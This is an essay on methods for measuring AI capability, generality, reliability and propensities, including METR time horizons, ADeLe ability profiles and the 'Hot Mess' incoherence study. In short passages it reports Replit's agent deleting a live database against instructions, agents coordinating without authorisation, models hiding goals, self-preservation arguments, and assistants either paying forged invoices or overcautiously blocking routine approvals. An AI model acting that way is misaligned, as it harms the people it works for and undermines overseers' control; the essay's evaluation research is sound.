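Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard (2025), in *On the Measure of a Model*, go further and argue that evaluation should rest on generality, with no appeal to an underlying "intelligence". Like Burden and Hernández-Orallo, they object that a mean score hides which tasks a system fails, and they conclude that an evaluation has to use the shape of the curve. That argument seems right. But their opening definition of generality is expected performance over all tasks, which is a mean, and the formula they later give for spread isn't the one from 2021, although they cite it as their source. It measures how far an agent's successes lie from their own average difficulty:

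S² = ∫ (h − h̄)² · ψ(h) dh

Here h̄ is the average difficulty of the successes. Agent A gets a spread of 1.5 instead of 0. Agent D also gets 1.5, because its successes cover an equally wide range and the formula ignores where that range lies. An agent that solved everything up to level 6 would get 4.24, which makes it look less general than the erratic agent B at 2.43. The 2021 formula avoids both problems, so it is the better choice for including generality in a risk profile.

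### How much depends on the difficulty scale

Every number so far depends on ranking the tasks correctly by difficulty. Evaluators can take difficulty from the task itself, such as the size of a maze, or from how often other systems fail it. To test how much the choice matters, Hernández-Orallo and colleagues compared two measures of difficulty using the same 419 programs and the same iris flowers, which the programs classified from their measurements. Capability and generality had a correlation of −0.32 when difficulty depended on how many of a flower's closest matches belonged to other species, and 0.11 when it depended on how many questions a decision tree needed to identify the flower.

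METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, uses the time a skilled person would need as its measure of difficulty. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, it fits a logistic curve to each model's results and finds the task length at which the predicted success rate is 50% or 80%. These lengths are the model's time horizons. The gap between them measures consistency, since, as Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, notes, the slope of the curve fixes their ratio:

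80% horizon ÷ 50% horizon = 4^(−1/β)

With a slope β of 1, the 80% horizon is a quarter of the 50% horizon, and with a slope of 2 it is half. For an agent like A, with a vertical drop, the two horizons would be equal.

METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) reports a 50% horizon of 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, the longest of any model METR had measured by that March, but an 80% horizon of only about one hour. The analyst then changed the data so that the model succeeded on every task shorter than 15 minutes. The 80% horizon rose to more than 2 hours, but the 50% horizon fell to 9 hours, even though the model's record had improved. A few failures on very easy tasks had flattened the whole curve, which lengthened the estimated 50% horizon. Area under the raw curve doesn't have this problem, because turning a failure into a success can only increase it. In METR's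 capability update of November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported that the abilities that matter for AI research were rising quickly and becoming harder to measure.

Errors in the difficulty scale also make systems look less consistent than they are. If one in five of the tasks at level 3 really belongs at level 4, agent A will appear to fail 20% of level 3. METR's estimates are noisy enough for this to matter. About 80% of individual human attempts take within a factor of three of the task's true length, and where METR has only a researcher's guess, 80% of the guesses are within a factor of four. *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, a forum post, fits an item response model to the same results and estimates that METR's 80% horizons are off by an order of magnitude. Zhao attributes a shift of that size to differences in difficulty between tasks that take people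 the same amount of time.

It is unclear whether METR's results can be used to distinguish one model's consistency from another's. When the analyst held out a group of related tasks and predicted a model's success on them from the rest, a single slope shared by all the models gave better predictions than a separate slope for each. Current language models may be about equally consistent, or some 230 tasks may be too few to estimate a slope for each model. Either way, if a risk profile ranked models by their slopes on this test, the ranking would mostly reflect noise.

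The same success rate can also result from two different patterns of failure. Agent B's 80% at level 1 might mean that it solves every task four times out of five, or that it always solves four-fifths of the tasks and never solves the rest. If it never solves certain tasks, a tester can look for what those tasks have in common and avoid giving the agent similar ones. METR usually runs each model several times on each task, and Zhao cites an analysis in which the runs in 83% of these sets either all succeeded or all failed, compared with about 60% if the runs had been independent. So failures are concentrated in particular tasks more than chance would suggest.

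Zhao also ran four experiments in which two reasoning models had to do a list of steps that a program could check. Doubling the number of steps made the models less accurate, on average, on the first steps, which were the same in both versions. The longer lists in the prompt seemed to account for the largest part of the effect. A model that reliably copies an account number as its only task may therefore copy it less reliably as the first step of a long task.

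### Control in a grid of pits

Burden and Hernández-Orallo add a third factor, control, meaning how regular and deliberate an agent's behaviour is, not whether people control the agent. They calculate control from entropy, a measure of how spread out the agent's movements are. An agent equally likely to be on any of 16 squares has an entropy of 4 bits, and one certain to be on a particular square has an entropy of 0. Control in an environment is the maximum possible entropy minus the expected entropy of the states the agent visits, so the first agent would have control of 0 and the second would have control of 4.

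The test world is a rectangular grid. An agent moves one square at a time in four directions and succeeds if it reaches a goal square within a fixed number of steps. Some squares are pits, and an agent that enters one stays there for the rest of the episode. The difficulty of a grid is one minus the probability that an agent moving at random would reach the goal. Risk is the probability of falling into a pit, averaged over all grids.

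On a grid of difficulty 0.7, the random agent succeeds 30% of the time by definition, so its characteristic curve is a straight line from 1 to 0 with an area of 0.5. A perfect agent has an area of 1. Burden and Hernández-Orallo describe the random agent as having low capability, but it has half the maximum capability on their scale.

They claim that an agent with more control has less risk. They reason that if its movements vary less in grids where it succeeds, it is less likely to stray from the successful path and so less likely to reach a pit. They give this argument in a paragraph and leave experiments for later.

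The problem is that control is averaged only over grids where the agent succeeds with a probability of at least 1 − δ, for some small δ. An agent that falls into a pit can't reach the goal, so its chance of falling into one is at most δ in each of these grids. If δ is 0.05, better control can reduce that risk by at most five percentage points. The average leaves out the other grids, where most of the falls could happen.

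Suppose there are 100 equally likely grids, and agents X and Y each succeed at least 95% of the time in the same 60. In the other 40, X walks into a pit, while Y stops on a safe square and waits for time to run out. X's risk is at least 0.40 and Y's is at most 0.03. If X also takes straighter routes in the 60 grids they both solve, it has more control than Y despite having more than ten times the risk.

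The claim can fail inside the 60 grids too. An agent that wanders over safe squares before reaching the goal has high entropy but no risk. One that goes straight to the goal in 96% of runs and straight into a pit in the other 4% has low entropy but some risk. An agent's control can also fall as it becomes safer. If it learns to solve grids where it used to fall into pits, but takes a different route each time, those grids now count towards the average and lower its control.

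Reducing an agent's departures from a safe path does reduce its falls when those departures are random and there are pits beside the path. Burden and Hernández-Orallo also accept that deliberate behaviour helps only when the agent's goals are compatible with safety. An agent that deliberately headed for the nearest pit would have excellent control and would still fall. It would therefore be better for a risk profile to record falls directly, over all grids, and to use control only to help explain them.

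### Breadth and consistency affect risk differently

The steepness of a curve measures consistency, but Burden and Hernández-Orallo's reasons why generality might be dangerous are mostly about breadth. They argue that a system able to do many kinds of tasks takes longer to make safe, because someone has to establish safety for all of them. This argument gives no reason to worry about the vertical drop in agent A's curve.

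Breadth adds hazards in two ways. An office assistant that handles travel bookings as well as invoices takes on the hazards of both, including those of handling passport numbers. The combination may also create hazards that neither job has alone, such as sending a passport scan to a supplier. With 3 kinds of work there are 3 pairs to check for such combined hazards, and with 10 there are 45, though not every pair will matter.

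Consistent agents are easier to check. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues show that if an agent with perfect generality solves a task, it also solves every easier one. A tester can then find its limit with a few well-chosen tasks and trust the agent on anything easier. If the firm later replaces it with an equally consistent and more capable agent, the new one will solve everything the old one solved. Neither guarantee holds for agent B, and a replacement with a larger area could easily fail at tasks that B solved.

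Burden and Hernández-Orallo point out, however, that when two agents have the same capability, the more consistent one does worse on hard tasks. At level 4, for example, A always fails, while B succeeds half the time. If the hardest tasks are also the most dangerous, and people give them to the agent anyway, A will do more damage. A's advantage therefore depends on someone knowing which tasks are too hard for it and making sure it isn't given them.

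The choice of test connects the two kinds of generality. A steep curve is evidence of breadth only over the subjects in the test, because a system that can't do one of those subjects will fail some tasks at every difficulty, which flattens its curve. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues illustrate this with an agent that gets everything wrong in one of four subjects. Its scores on six groups of tasks vary little, which makes it look general, but it does no better on easy items than on hard ones. Similarly, CSER's translation system might have a perfect curve on a translation test and a flat, low one on a test that also covered cooking and tax law.

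A system can also be broad and consistent without being very capable, like an assistant that does many kinds of jobs but only simple ones. CSER has a project on what a safe trade-off between generality and capability would look like, and Hernández-Orallo and colleagues suggest that developers could make general systems safer by limiting the systems' resources, and therefore their capability. This would keep much of the usefulness of breadth while excluding difficult tasks, where an agent's methods are hardest to foresee.

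### Does risk rise with capability and generality?

The argument that risk rises with capability depends mainly on unpredictability, which is greatest when an agent is more capable than the person trying to predict it. Burden and Hernández-Orallo call this Vingean uncertainty. It applies more to the agent's methods than to its results. For example, a spectator can't predict a strong chess program's moves but can be fairly sure that it will win. High consistency may make the result even more predictable, but it doesn't help predict the side effects along the way, which could account for much of the harm.

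Capability and generality may also be more dangerous together. Burden and Hernández-Orallo cite Omohundro's argument that a system with both may try to preserve itself and acquire resources. They add that a system that gains influence over its surroundings can take new actions, which may make it more capable, and that a more capable system may find weaknesses that give it more influence. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, shares the Singapore group's concern about systems that combine autonomy, generality and intelligence. These are all arguments about mechanisms, and none includes measurements of how harm changes with capability.

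Risk doesn't always rise with capability. Incompetent systems cause accidents, and agent B would be a worse choice than A for almost any job with parts that are both easy and important. In March 2018, an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board found that the car's software kept changing its classification of Herzberg and didn't account for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk. Most human drivers would find that an easy case, and a more capable and consistent system would probably have braked. The safety driver, whose job was to catch such failures, was looking at a phone.

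Narrow systems can also be dangerous because they are very good at one thing. Biological design models learn from protein or genetic sequences and propose new ones. Such a model can't hold a conversation, but it might help a skilled user design a more harmful toxin or virus. *Dual use of artificial-intelligence-powered drug discovery* (Urbina et al., 2022) describes a similar case in chemistry. The researchers took a program that designs drug molecules and normally penalises toxicity, and made it reward toxicity instead. In less than six hours it proposed 40,000 molecules that met their threshold, including the nerve agent VX, though they didn't make any of them.

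A single characteristic curve can miss a system that is dangerous in only one subject. Suppose a test covers 100 subjects equally, and a model solves everything up to level 5 in one subject and nothing in the other 99. Its success rate is 0.01 at each level up to 5, so its capability is 0.05, compared with 3.0 for agents A and B. If that subject is toxin design, the model may still be the most dangerous of the three. Evaluators can avoid this problem by plotting a separate curve for each dangerous subject and never averaging those curves with the rest.

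A design program's narrowness limits the danger somewhat, because its user must be able to judge its suggestions, obtain materials and do the laboratory work, and few people can do all of that. A broad assistant could help with some of those steps, and an agent that can run the design program would require less skill and work from its user. Two products whose separate profiles look acceptable might therefore need a joint profile if people can easily connect them.

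## Predicting where a system will fail

A characteristic curve shows how often a system succeeds at each level of difficulty, but the owner of an office assistant may want to know whether it will get a particular invoice right. That depends on what makes the invoice difficult, since an assistant that is excellent at arithmetic may know very little about import duty.

ADeLe (Annotated Demand Levels) is a method for predicting where language models will fail. Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues describe it in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, published in *Nature* in 2026. They rate tasks and models on the same 18 scales, so that anyone can compare a task's demands with a model's abilities.

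### Eighteen scales for tasks and models

The method begins with 18 rubrics, each a written guide for rating one demand of a task from 0 to 5 or more. Eleven cover mental abilities such as logical reasoning and verbal comprehension, and five cover branches of knowledge. The other two cover how unusual the task is and how long a competent person would need to do it, which can make a task harder without calling for any particular ability. In the Sally–Anne test, for example, Anne moves a marble while Sally is away, and the question is where Sally will look for it. This might rate 4 for understanding other minds and 0 for quantitative reasoning.

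Zhou and colleagues wanted a level to mean roughly the same thing on every scale. As a rule of thumb, an item is at level 3 if a random group of 1,000 people would almost always include someone who could answer it, and at level 4 if that would take a group of 10,000. They based this on judgement and education statistics, not on trials with real groups.

GPT-4o, a language model from OpenAI, rates each item by applying a rubric, reasoning step by step, and giving a level. To check these ratings, five of the researchers rated 50 items on each scale, with three of them rating each item, and settled their larger disagreements by discussion. Their agreement with GPT-4o averaged 0.86 on an index where 0.7 usually counts as good. Each item also gets a nineteenth number, the chance that a random guess would be wrong, which is 75% for a question with four options.

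The full set has 16,108 items from 63 tasks in 20 existing benchmarks, on subjects including law, chemistry and medical calculations. Zhou and colleagues tested 15 models on it: six from OpenAI, five versions of Meta's Llama, and four from DeepSeek. Some are reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer. Overall success rates ranged from 10% for OpenAI's early model Babbage-002 to 84% for its reasoning model o1.

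Zhou and colleagues next plot each model's success against the level of demand on one scale at a time. A chemistry question may also need difficult logic, which would distort the chemistry curve, so at each level they keep only the items on which no other demand is higher. They fit a logistic curve to the results and take the area under it as the model's ability. The largest Llama model has an ability of 4.3 in natural science, which means it would get about half the items at that level wrong.

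The 18 abilities form the model's ability profile. In these profiles, knowledge depended mostly on a model's size, while reasoning models did better at logic and, more surprisingly, at understanding other minds. The profiles also help explain why a model's average score on one benchmark is a poor guide to its score on another. Microsoft's *ADeLe*, a plain-language account of the method, reports that the same model can score above 90% on one "reasoning" test and below 15% on a more demanding one.

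### One item, from demands to predicted success

The supplement to *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* contains a predictor simple enough to work by hand. It subtracts the demand from the ability on each scale, and the logistic function σ turns the gap into a probability:

Chance of success on one scale = σ(ability − demand)

The method then takes a kind of average across the scales. Zhou and colleagues illustrate the comparison with a system that has abilities of 1, 2, 4 and 2, and an item with demands of 0, 4, 1 and 0. Suppose the item is a question about which tax rate applies to an invoice from abroad, and the four scales are those in this table.

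| Scale | Ability | Demand | Gap | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verbal expression | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.73 |
| Applied knowledge | 2 | 4 | −2 | 0.12 |
| Quantitative reasoning | 4 | 1 | 3 | 0.95 |
| Understanding other minds | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0.88 |

If we leave out the term for lucky guesses and use a geometric mean, the predicted chance of success is

(0.73 × 0.12 × 0.95 × 0.88)^(1/4) ≈ 0.52

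Zhou and colleagues predict failure on this item because the second ability is too low. That seems right, since good arithmetic can't make up for not knowing the tax rule. But the formula gives slightly better than even odds of success, because the three comfortable gaps raise the average. If the weakest ability alone determined the result, the chance of success would be 12%. With all 18 scales in the average, a single shortfall would count for even less. The formula is therefore better at ranking items than at giving probabilities. In the version that ranked items best, the predicted probabilities were off by about 11 percentage points on average.

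The main predictor instead learns from the model's record. It is a random forest, which combines many decision trees, each of which runs a series of checks on the item's 19 numbers. Zhou and colleagues train a separate forest on each model's right and wrong answers, so a forest can learn that the model usually gets an item wrong when it lacks the knowledge the item requires. Training and testing a forest takes about four seconds on a laptop processor.

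### How accurate the predictions are

Zhou and colleagues measure a predictor's accuracy mainly with a statistic called AUROC. Given one random item that the model got right and one that it got wrong, AUROC is the probability that the predictor gave the first item the higher chance of success. A perfect predictor scores 1. A coin toss scores 0.5, and so does predicting the model's average success rate for every item, because that gives every item the same chance.

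They compared the forest with two predictors that use the text of the question. One uses word embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent the meanings of words. The other is a small Llama model that they trained for this purpose for about 300 hours on a specialised processor. The table gives averages over the 15 models, weighted towards the more accurate ones. "New tasks" means that the predictor saw no items from that task in training, and "new benchmarks" means that it saw none from the whole benchmark.

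| Predictor | Familiar tasks | New tasks | New benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forest with all 19 numbers | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.75 |
| Word embeddings | 0.81 | 0.74 | 0.48 |
| Specially trained Llama | 0.84 | 0.79 | 0.69 |
| Forest with only unusualness, length and guessability | 0.74 | 0.70 | 0.64 |

On familiar tasks, the ratings are no better than the trained Llama at telling successes from failures, but they have an advantage on new benchmarks, where word embeddings become useless. A predictor that relies on wording can learn that a model does badly on questions phrased a certain way, and that pattern may not hold elsewhere.

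The last row shows that three numbers describing no particular ability are enough for a fairly good prediction, so part of the method's success comes from features such as whether a question is multiple choice. These features aren't essential, though, because a forest without them still reaches 0.73 on new benchmarks.

GPT-4o was the easiest model to predict, with an AUROC of 0.88 on familiar tasks. It had also rated the tasks' demands, and Zhou and colleagues had dropped items when two automatic graders disagreed about whether GPT-4o's answer was right. Both choices could have made it look more predictable than it is, though the largest Llama model was close behind at 0.87. Microsoft reports about 88% accuracy on new tasks, but this appears to be GPT-4o's AUROC on familiar ones, which isn't the percentage of predictions that were correct.

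For the firm with the office assistant, the predicted probabilities matter more than the ranking, and how precise they need to be depends on what a mistake costs. If a wrong payment costs £500 and a human check costs £5, the firm should check every payment with more than a 1% chance of being wrong. The forest's probabilities were off by about 1 percentage point on familiar tasks and 4 points on new benchmarks, and these errors are too large for a 1% threshold. If a mistake costs only £20, the threshold rises to 25%, and the predictions could save many checks.

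### A wrong answer is not the same as harm

ADeLe covers only text items with one objectively right answer, and Zhou and colleagues excluded tasks that needed long answers. Few items are at level 5 or above. The ADeLe Team acknowledges that much more powerful models and agents have appeared since the first version came out in March 2025, and is asking other researchers to help extend the scales. The accuracy figures may not hold for an agent doing a long task, such as working through an inbox for an afternoon.

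ADeLe counts every wrong answer equally, but some errors do far more harm than others, so even a perfect prediction of wrong answers would not predict harm. The office assistant might be likely to get the date wrong in a reminder, which hardly matters, and very unlikely to pay a forged invoice, which could matter a great deal. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026), a review of the field, describes the severity of agents' failures as heavy-tailed, with most failures benign and a few catastrophic.

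For misuse, such as forging a supplier's letter, a high predicted chance of success means a greater risk. An evaluator could use the ability profile to estimate which harmful tasks a model is able to do, but not whether it would carry them out if asked. The supplement describes the study as "purely focused on capabilities" and suggests adding safety demands in future.

### Whether better models fail more predictably

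An earlier study, *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable* (Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues, *Nature*, 2024), compared older and newer models in the GPT, Llama and BLOOM families. The newer ones solved more hard problems but still failed on some that people found easy, so users could not safely skip checking the answers at any level of difficulty. The newer models also tended to give a plausible wrong answer where an older model would have avoided the question.

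According to research summarized in the supplement to the 2026 study, people's predictions of AI systems' performance became less reliable as the systems became more capable. Carlini found that people were only marginally better than chance at predicting what GPT-4 could do. Vafa and colleagues found that people who have seen some of a model's answers overestimate how well it will do, particularly with larger models and high stakes.

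A trained predictor may not share these difficulties, and Zhou and colleagues' results for individual models allow a rough comparison. In the Llama family, failures became easier to predict as the models grew. From the smallest model to the largest, AUROC rose from 0.79 to 0.87 on familiar tasks and from 0.72 to 0.82 on new benchmarks. The reasoning models don't fit this pattern. On new benchmarks, AUROC was 0.71 for o1 but 0.83 for the less capable GPT-4o, and it stayed near 0.70 for all four DeepSeek models despite large differences in their ability.

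Zhou and colleagues attribute the weaker results for the strongest models mainly to a shortage of hard items, which leaves the predictor with few failures to learn from. The randomness settings may also have contributed. They ran the reasoning models with some randomness in word choice, as the developers required or recommended, and the other models with as little as possible. A model that answers differently each time is harder to predict item by item, whatever its ability. The comparison therefore counts against any simple claim that better models are easier to predict, but it doesn't show that reasoning makes failures inherently less predictable.

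### The reliability of agents

An agent can be unreliable in more ways than a model that answers one question at a time. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models as agents on two benchmarks and found that reliability had improved only slightly over two years of rising accuracy. They mention Replit's coding assistant, which deleted a company's live database despite instructions not to.

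They divide reliability into consistency, robustness, predictability and safety, and measure these with twelve metrics. Robustness is the share of its normal success rate that an agent keeps when a tool fails, a date format changes or the user rephrases the request. Predictability compares the agent's stated confidence with its results. For consistency of outcome, they run each task several times and calculate

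Consistency = (2p − 1)²

where p is the share of runs that succeed. An agent that succeeds in all ten runs of a task scores 1, one that succeeds in nine scores 0.64, and one that succeeds in five scores 0. An agent that fails all ten also scores 1, since its owner at least knows what to expect.

Rabanser and colleagues describe the metrics as independent of accuracy, but this formula for consistency partly depends on it. When an agent begins to solve a task it used to fail every time, its consistency on that task falls, and recovers only once the agent succeeds in most runs. Slow progress in consistency may therefore partly reflect agents starting to solve tasks that used to be beyond them. The inconsistency is still a problem for an owner who has already given them those tasks.

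The safety score is one minus the product of the probability that an agent breaks a rule and the average severity when it does. An agent that commits a minor violation (severity 0.25) in 4% of tasks and one that commits a grave violation (severity 1) in 1% of tasks both score 0.99. Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out of their overall score because an average can hide rare disasters, and they treat any decline in safety as a separate constraint.

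### Systematic and random errors

An owner can work around errors that recur on the same tasks. When errors vary from run to run, even a perfect predictor could only give the probability of failure on a given run.

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, measured how much of each kind current models produce. Most of them worked at or with Anthropic, the developer of Claude. They used a standard decomposition from statistics:

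Error = Bias² + Variance

Bias is the systematic part of the error, and variance is the part that changes from run to run. If a model answers a multiple-choice question 30 times and always picks the same wrong option, its error is all bias. If its answers vary among the options, much of the error is variance. Error-incoherence is the share of the total error that comes from variance.

Incoherence is the share of a model's error that comes from variance, so it can rise while a model improves. For example, a model with an error of 0.20, of which 0.05 is variance, has an incoherence of 25%. A better model with an error of 0.10, of which 0.06 is variance, has an incoherence of 60%, even though its total error is half as large and its systematic error is 0.04 rather than 0.15.

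An owner can reduce variance by averaging the answers from several runs, which divides the variance by the number of runs but leaves the bias unchanged. With six runs, the better model's error would fall from 0.10 to 0.05, while the other's would fall only from 0.20 to about 0.16. Hägele and colleagues confirmed with o4-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model, that variance falls at this rate. But averaging doesn't work for actions that nobody can undo, so the firm could use it when its assistant assigns invoices to accounts but not when it makes payments.

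The study covered Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and Alibaba's Qwen3 family of open models. The tasks included science and general-knowledge questions, repairs to real software, and questions about AI risk, such as how the model would respond to being disconnected. Hägele and colleagues collected at least 30 answers to each question, except where they say otherwise.

Incoherence rose with the length of the models' reasoning and with the number of actions they took, in every setting. Longer reasoning usually means a harder question, but even among answers to the same question, those with longer than usual reasoning were markedly more incoherent than the shorter ones. Their accuracy was about the same. Giving the models a larger budget for reasoning had a much weaker effect and, if anything, reduced incoherence slightly.

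Larger Qwen3 models were more accurate on all groups of questions. As model size increased, the remaining errors became less incoherent on easy questions and more incoherent on the hardest ones, although Hägele and colleagues call the trend on the hardest questions noisy. They found a clearer version of it in an artificial task, where they trained small models to imitate a program that searches step by step for the lowest point of a mathematical function. As those models grew, bias fell much faster than variance, so they seemed to learn the correct goal sooner than they learned to pursue it consistently.

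For software repairs, the score depends on which of a set of tests the repaired program passes, and the arithmetic for a single test shows how to read the measure. If an agent passes the test in a proportion p of its runs, then

Error = 1 − p

Bias² = (1 − p)²

Variance = p(1 − p)

Incoherence, the variance divided by the error, equals the pass rate p. An agent that passes nine times in ten is 90% incoherent, and one that passes once in ten is 10% incoherent, although both have a variance of 0.09. High incoherence can therefore be a by-product of success, which is a reason not to treat it as a defect in itself. This can't easily explain the finding about longer action sequences, because the longer and shorter runs had similar success rates.

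### Accidents or the wrong goal

Extrapolating from these results, Hägele and colleagues expect advanced AI's failures at complex tasks to look more like industrial accidents than the consistent pursuit of a goal nobody intended. The idea goes back to a blog post by Sohl-Dickstein (2023), one of the co-authors, who argued that fears of misaligned superintelligence assume extremely coherent behaviour, while humans, "the smartest creatures on the planet", often act on conflicting aims.

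There are two arguments for expecting the pattern to continue. The first is that a language model is not built to optimise anything, and training a system with so many possible behaviours to pursue one fixed goal should be difficult. The second is that small random errors accumulate over a long task unless something corrects them. Both are plausible, but developers are working hard on these problems because customers want agents that can stick to a goal for days.

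The evidence does not fully support the conclusion because incoherence is measured as the proportion of error that comes from variance. The forum post *Anthropic's “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case* gives the example of a model with a tiny variance and a far tinier bias. The model would count as almost completely incoherent, but we could not infer from this whether it might act against our interests. A rock would count as perfectly coherent because its behavior does not vary. Another post, *the hot mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes*, accepts the finding about longer reasoning but argues that the single figure combines at least three kinds of failure with different causes and remedies.

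The choice of tasks limits the inference further. Nearly all of them had a known right answer, and Hägele and colleagues believe that none had a seriously flawed training objective. A flawed objective, such as rewarding the assistant only for the number of invoices it clears, is one of the main ways a model could acquire the wrong goal, and a science quiz would not reveal that goal. Hägele and colleagues accept this point. They expect that when an objective is flawed, the errors it causes will dominate as other errors shrink, and they conclude that research on flawed objectives has become more important.

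A model that was hiding a goal would also have little reason to answer quiz questions wrongly, so its error would be low, and the remaining error could be as random as any other model's. The first of the two forum posts criticizes the study for more or less assuming that such models don't exist.

A system can also behave inconsistently while pursuing a stable goal. An embezzler who uses a different method each month looks erratic in the records, but the money always ends up in the same account. In a comment on *The hot mess theory of AI misalignment*, the forum version of Sohl-Dickstein's post, a reader points out that humans are a hot mess and still build helicopters and roads, and that a system good enough at achieving outcomes is dangerous either way. A commenter on the first post defends the idea that coherence need not grow with ability by arguing that Google is probably less coherent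 than when it had fewer than ten employees, and far more capable. The example supports the opposing view at least as well, since few people would say that Google has become less able to pursue its interests.

Evidence of purposeful failure also comes from outside the laboratory tests. In August 2026, METR described a large number of AI agents that coordinated with each other in ways their developer had not authorised. Such coordination is hard to explain as random error.

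The results do support the narrower claim that, on long tasks with a right answer, much of what goes wrong varies from one run to the next. An owner should therefore expect an assistant to fail occasionally at things it has done correctly many times, which is a good reason to limit the payments it can make and keep a person in charge of irreversible steps. It is still worth looking for wrong goals, because they may cause a large share of the harm even if they cause few of the errors.

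## Measuring tendencies as well as abilities

An AI office assistant that can recognise a forged invoice may still pay it to finish the job sooner, or may become so wary that it stops paying anyone. Evaluators can't measure such propensities just by adding scales to the ability profile, because more of a propensity is not always better.

### Why a propensity needs two limits

In item response theory, extra ability can only raise the chance of success, whereas too little or too much caution can cause failure. An assistant with too little caution pays a forged invoice. One with too much asks the finance director to approve every £4 train ticket, until the director approves everything without reading it.

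*Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (February 2026), by Romero-Alvarado and colleagues, gives each test item two limits instead of a single difficulty. A system is likely to succeed if its propensity lies between the limits, a range they call the ideal band. One of their items offers a choice between $10 for certain, a 50% chance of $30 and a 1% chance of $500. These are worth $10, $15 and $5 on average, so the second is the right answer. A reckless system takes the 1% chance, and an overcautious one takes the certain $10. On a scale of risk aversion from −3 (reckless) to 3 (paralysed by caution), the band for this item runs from −3 to 1.

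The band is wider when the biased choice is much worse than the correct one. Suppose a system prefers red and must choose the pot with more money in it. If the red pot holds $100 and the blue pot $101, a slight preference for red is enough to make it fail. If the blue pot holds $200, only a strong preference will. The band has no limits if colour is irrelevant to the task, whereas a task that requires neutrality has a narrow band around zero.

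### The two-sided formula

The formula starts as the product of two logistic curves, one for each limit:

σ(a(θ − l)) × σ(a(u − θ))

Here θ is the system's propensity, l and u are the lower and upper limits, and a is the slope. The first factor is small when the system has too little of the propensity, and the second is small when it has too much.

The plain product has a flaw, which is that even a system in the exact middle of the band has less than a 100% chance of success. With a slope of 1, the chance peaks at 0.78 for the gambling item and at only 0.39 for an item whose band is one level wide. But a question that leaves little room for bias shouldn't be hard for a system with no bias. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues correct this by sharpening the slope for narrow bands and then dividing by the value at the midpoint. If r is half the width of the band,

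a′ = a + e^(1/r) − 1

P = σ(a′(θ − l)) × σ(a′(u − θ)) ÷ σ(a′r)²

For the gambling item r is 2, so a slope of 1 becomes e^0.5, or about 1.65, and the divisor is about 0.93.

| Risk aversion θ | Lower-limit factor | Upper-limit factor | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.964 | 0.964 | 1 |
| 0 | 0.993 | 0.839 | 0.90 |
| 1 | 0.999 | 0.500 | 0.54 |
| 3 | 1.000 | 0.036 | 0.04 |

The chance at either limit is close to one half, so difficulty keeps the meaning it has in the ordinary formula. With a slope of 1, the chance at the limits is between 0.50 and 0.57, however wide the band. Mathematically, a capability is a propensity that a system can't have too much of, because when the upper limit goes to infinity, the second factor becomes 1 and the formula reduces to the ordinary one for capability.

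To measure a system, an evaluator gives it many items with known bands and finds the value of θ that makes the system's pattern of right and wrong answers most probable. A simpler method is to find the level at which the system does best on items whose bands include that level. In a simulation where the true value of θ was −1.5, the simpler method gave −1.09 and the full calculation gave −1.51.

### Steering models with prompts

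Romero-Alvarado and colleagues tried the formula on twelve language models, including OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 and models from six open families. They measured four propensities: a preference for red over blue, risk aversion, introversion, and ultracrepidarianism, the habit of giving opinions on subjects one knows nothing about. For each propensity, they wrote about 250 easy questions with three options, so that a wrong answer would usually reflect bias rather than a lack of ability. GPT-4.1, another OpenAI model, set the limits of each band by applying a written rubric.

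Each model answered under seven standing instructions that told it how biased to be, from extremely one way (−3) to extremely the other (+3), and once with no such instruction. The instructed and measured levels correlated at 0.9 or higher in 37 of the 48 combinations of model and propensity. Introversion accounted for most of the exceptions. Only four models reached 0.9 on it, and NVIDIA's Nemotron hardly responded to the instructions, with a correlation of 0.12.

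By default, some models had clear tendencies. Llama 3.2's risk aversion was −2.79, close to the reckless end of the scale, and GPT-4o's was −1.34. With these values and a slope of 1, the formula gives Llama 3.2 about a 63% chance of choosing the right gamble and GPT-4o about a 99% chance. Both models can easily do the arithmetic, so an ability score would be a poor guide to this difference.

They then tested whether propensities help to predict success elsewhere. They took 360 questions from two existing datasets, each with a passage of text, and chose them so that half had no answer in the passage and the model should decline. They steered each model to be diffident, neutral or overconfident, then used a random forest to predict which questions it would get right. They compared predictions based on the 18 ADeLe ability ratings alone with predictions that also used a rating of how overconfident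 or diffident a model could be and still get the question right.

The extra rating raised the average AUROC (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect) by 0.016 to 0.019. For neutral models, it rose from 0.673 to 0.689. Of the 27 individual results Romero-Alvarado and colleagues list, 18 improved and 8 got worse. They repeated the comparison on six existing tests that were not built around a propensity, including American admission tests for college and law school. When the forest had trained on questions from the same tests, the gain was 0.0015, which could easily be due to chance. On an entirely new test, the gain was 0.019, and ten of twelve models became easier to predict (p = 0.007).

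These gains are real but small. Exams may not show larger ones, because being bold, sociable or fond of red has little effect on marks. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues expect propensities to matter more for agents on long tasks and in social settings, but they haven't tested these cases yet.

They also conclude that propensities measured on one benchmark predict behaviour on others, but the evidence for this is less direct. The forest's inputs, as they describe them, are ratings of the questions rather than the models' measured propensities, so the gain mainly shows that the new ratings contain information missing from the ability ratings. A stricter test would measure a model's overconfidence on the easy questions, put that number into the two-sided formula, and check how well the formula predicts the model's answers to the other 360 questions.

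### A battery of 28 propensities

Four propensities, one of which is a preference for red, don't make much of a profile. *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (Romero, Li and colleagues, 2026), published in October, provides rubrics and test items for 28 propensities. These include risk aversion, impatience for rewards, the need for power, the five main traits of personality psychology, altruism, Machiavellianism and ten values such as security and tradition. Several of the researchers had worked on the original formula.

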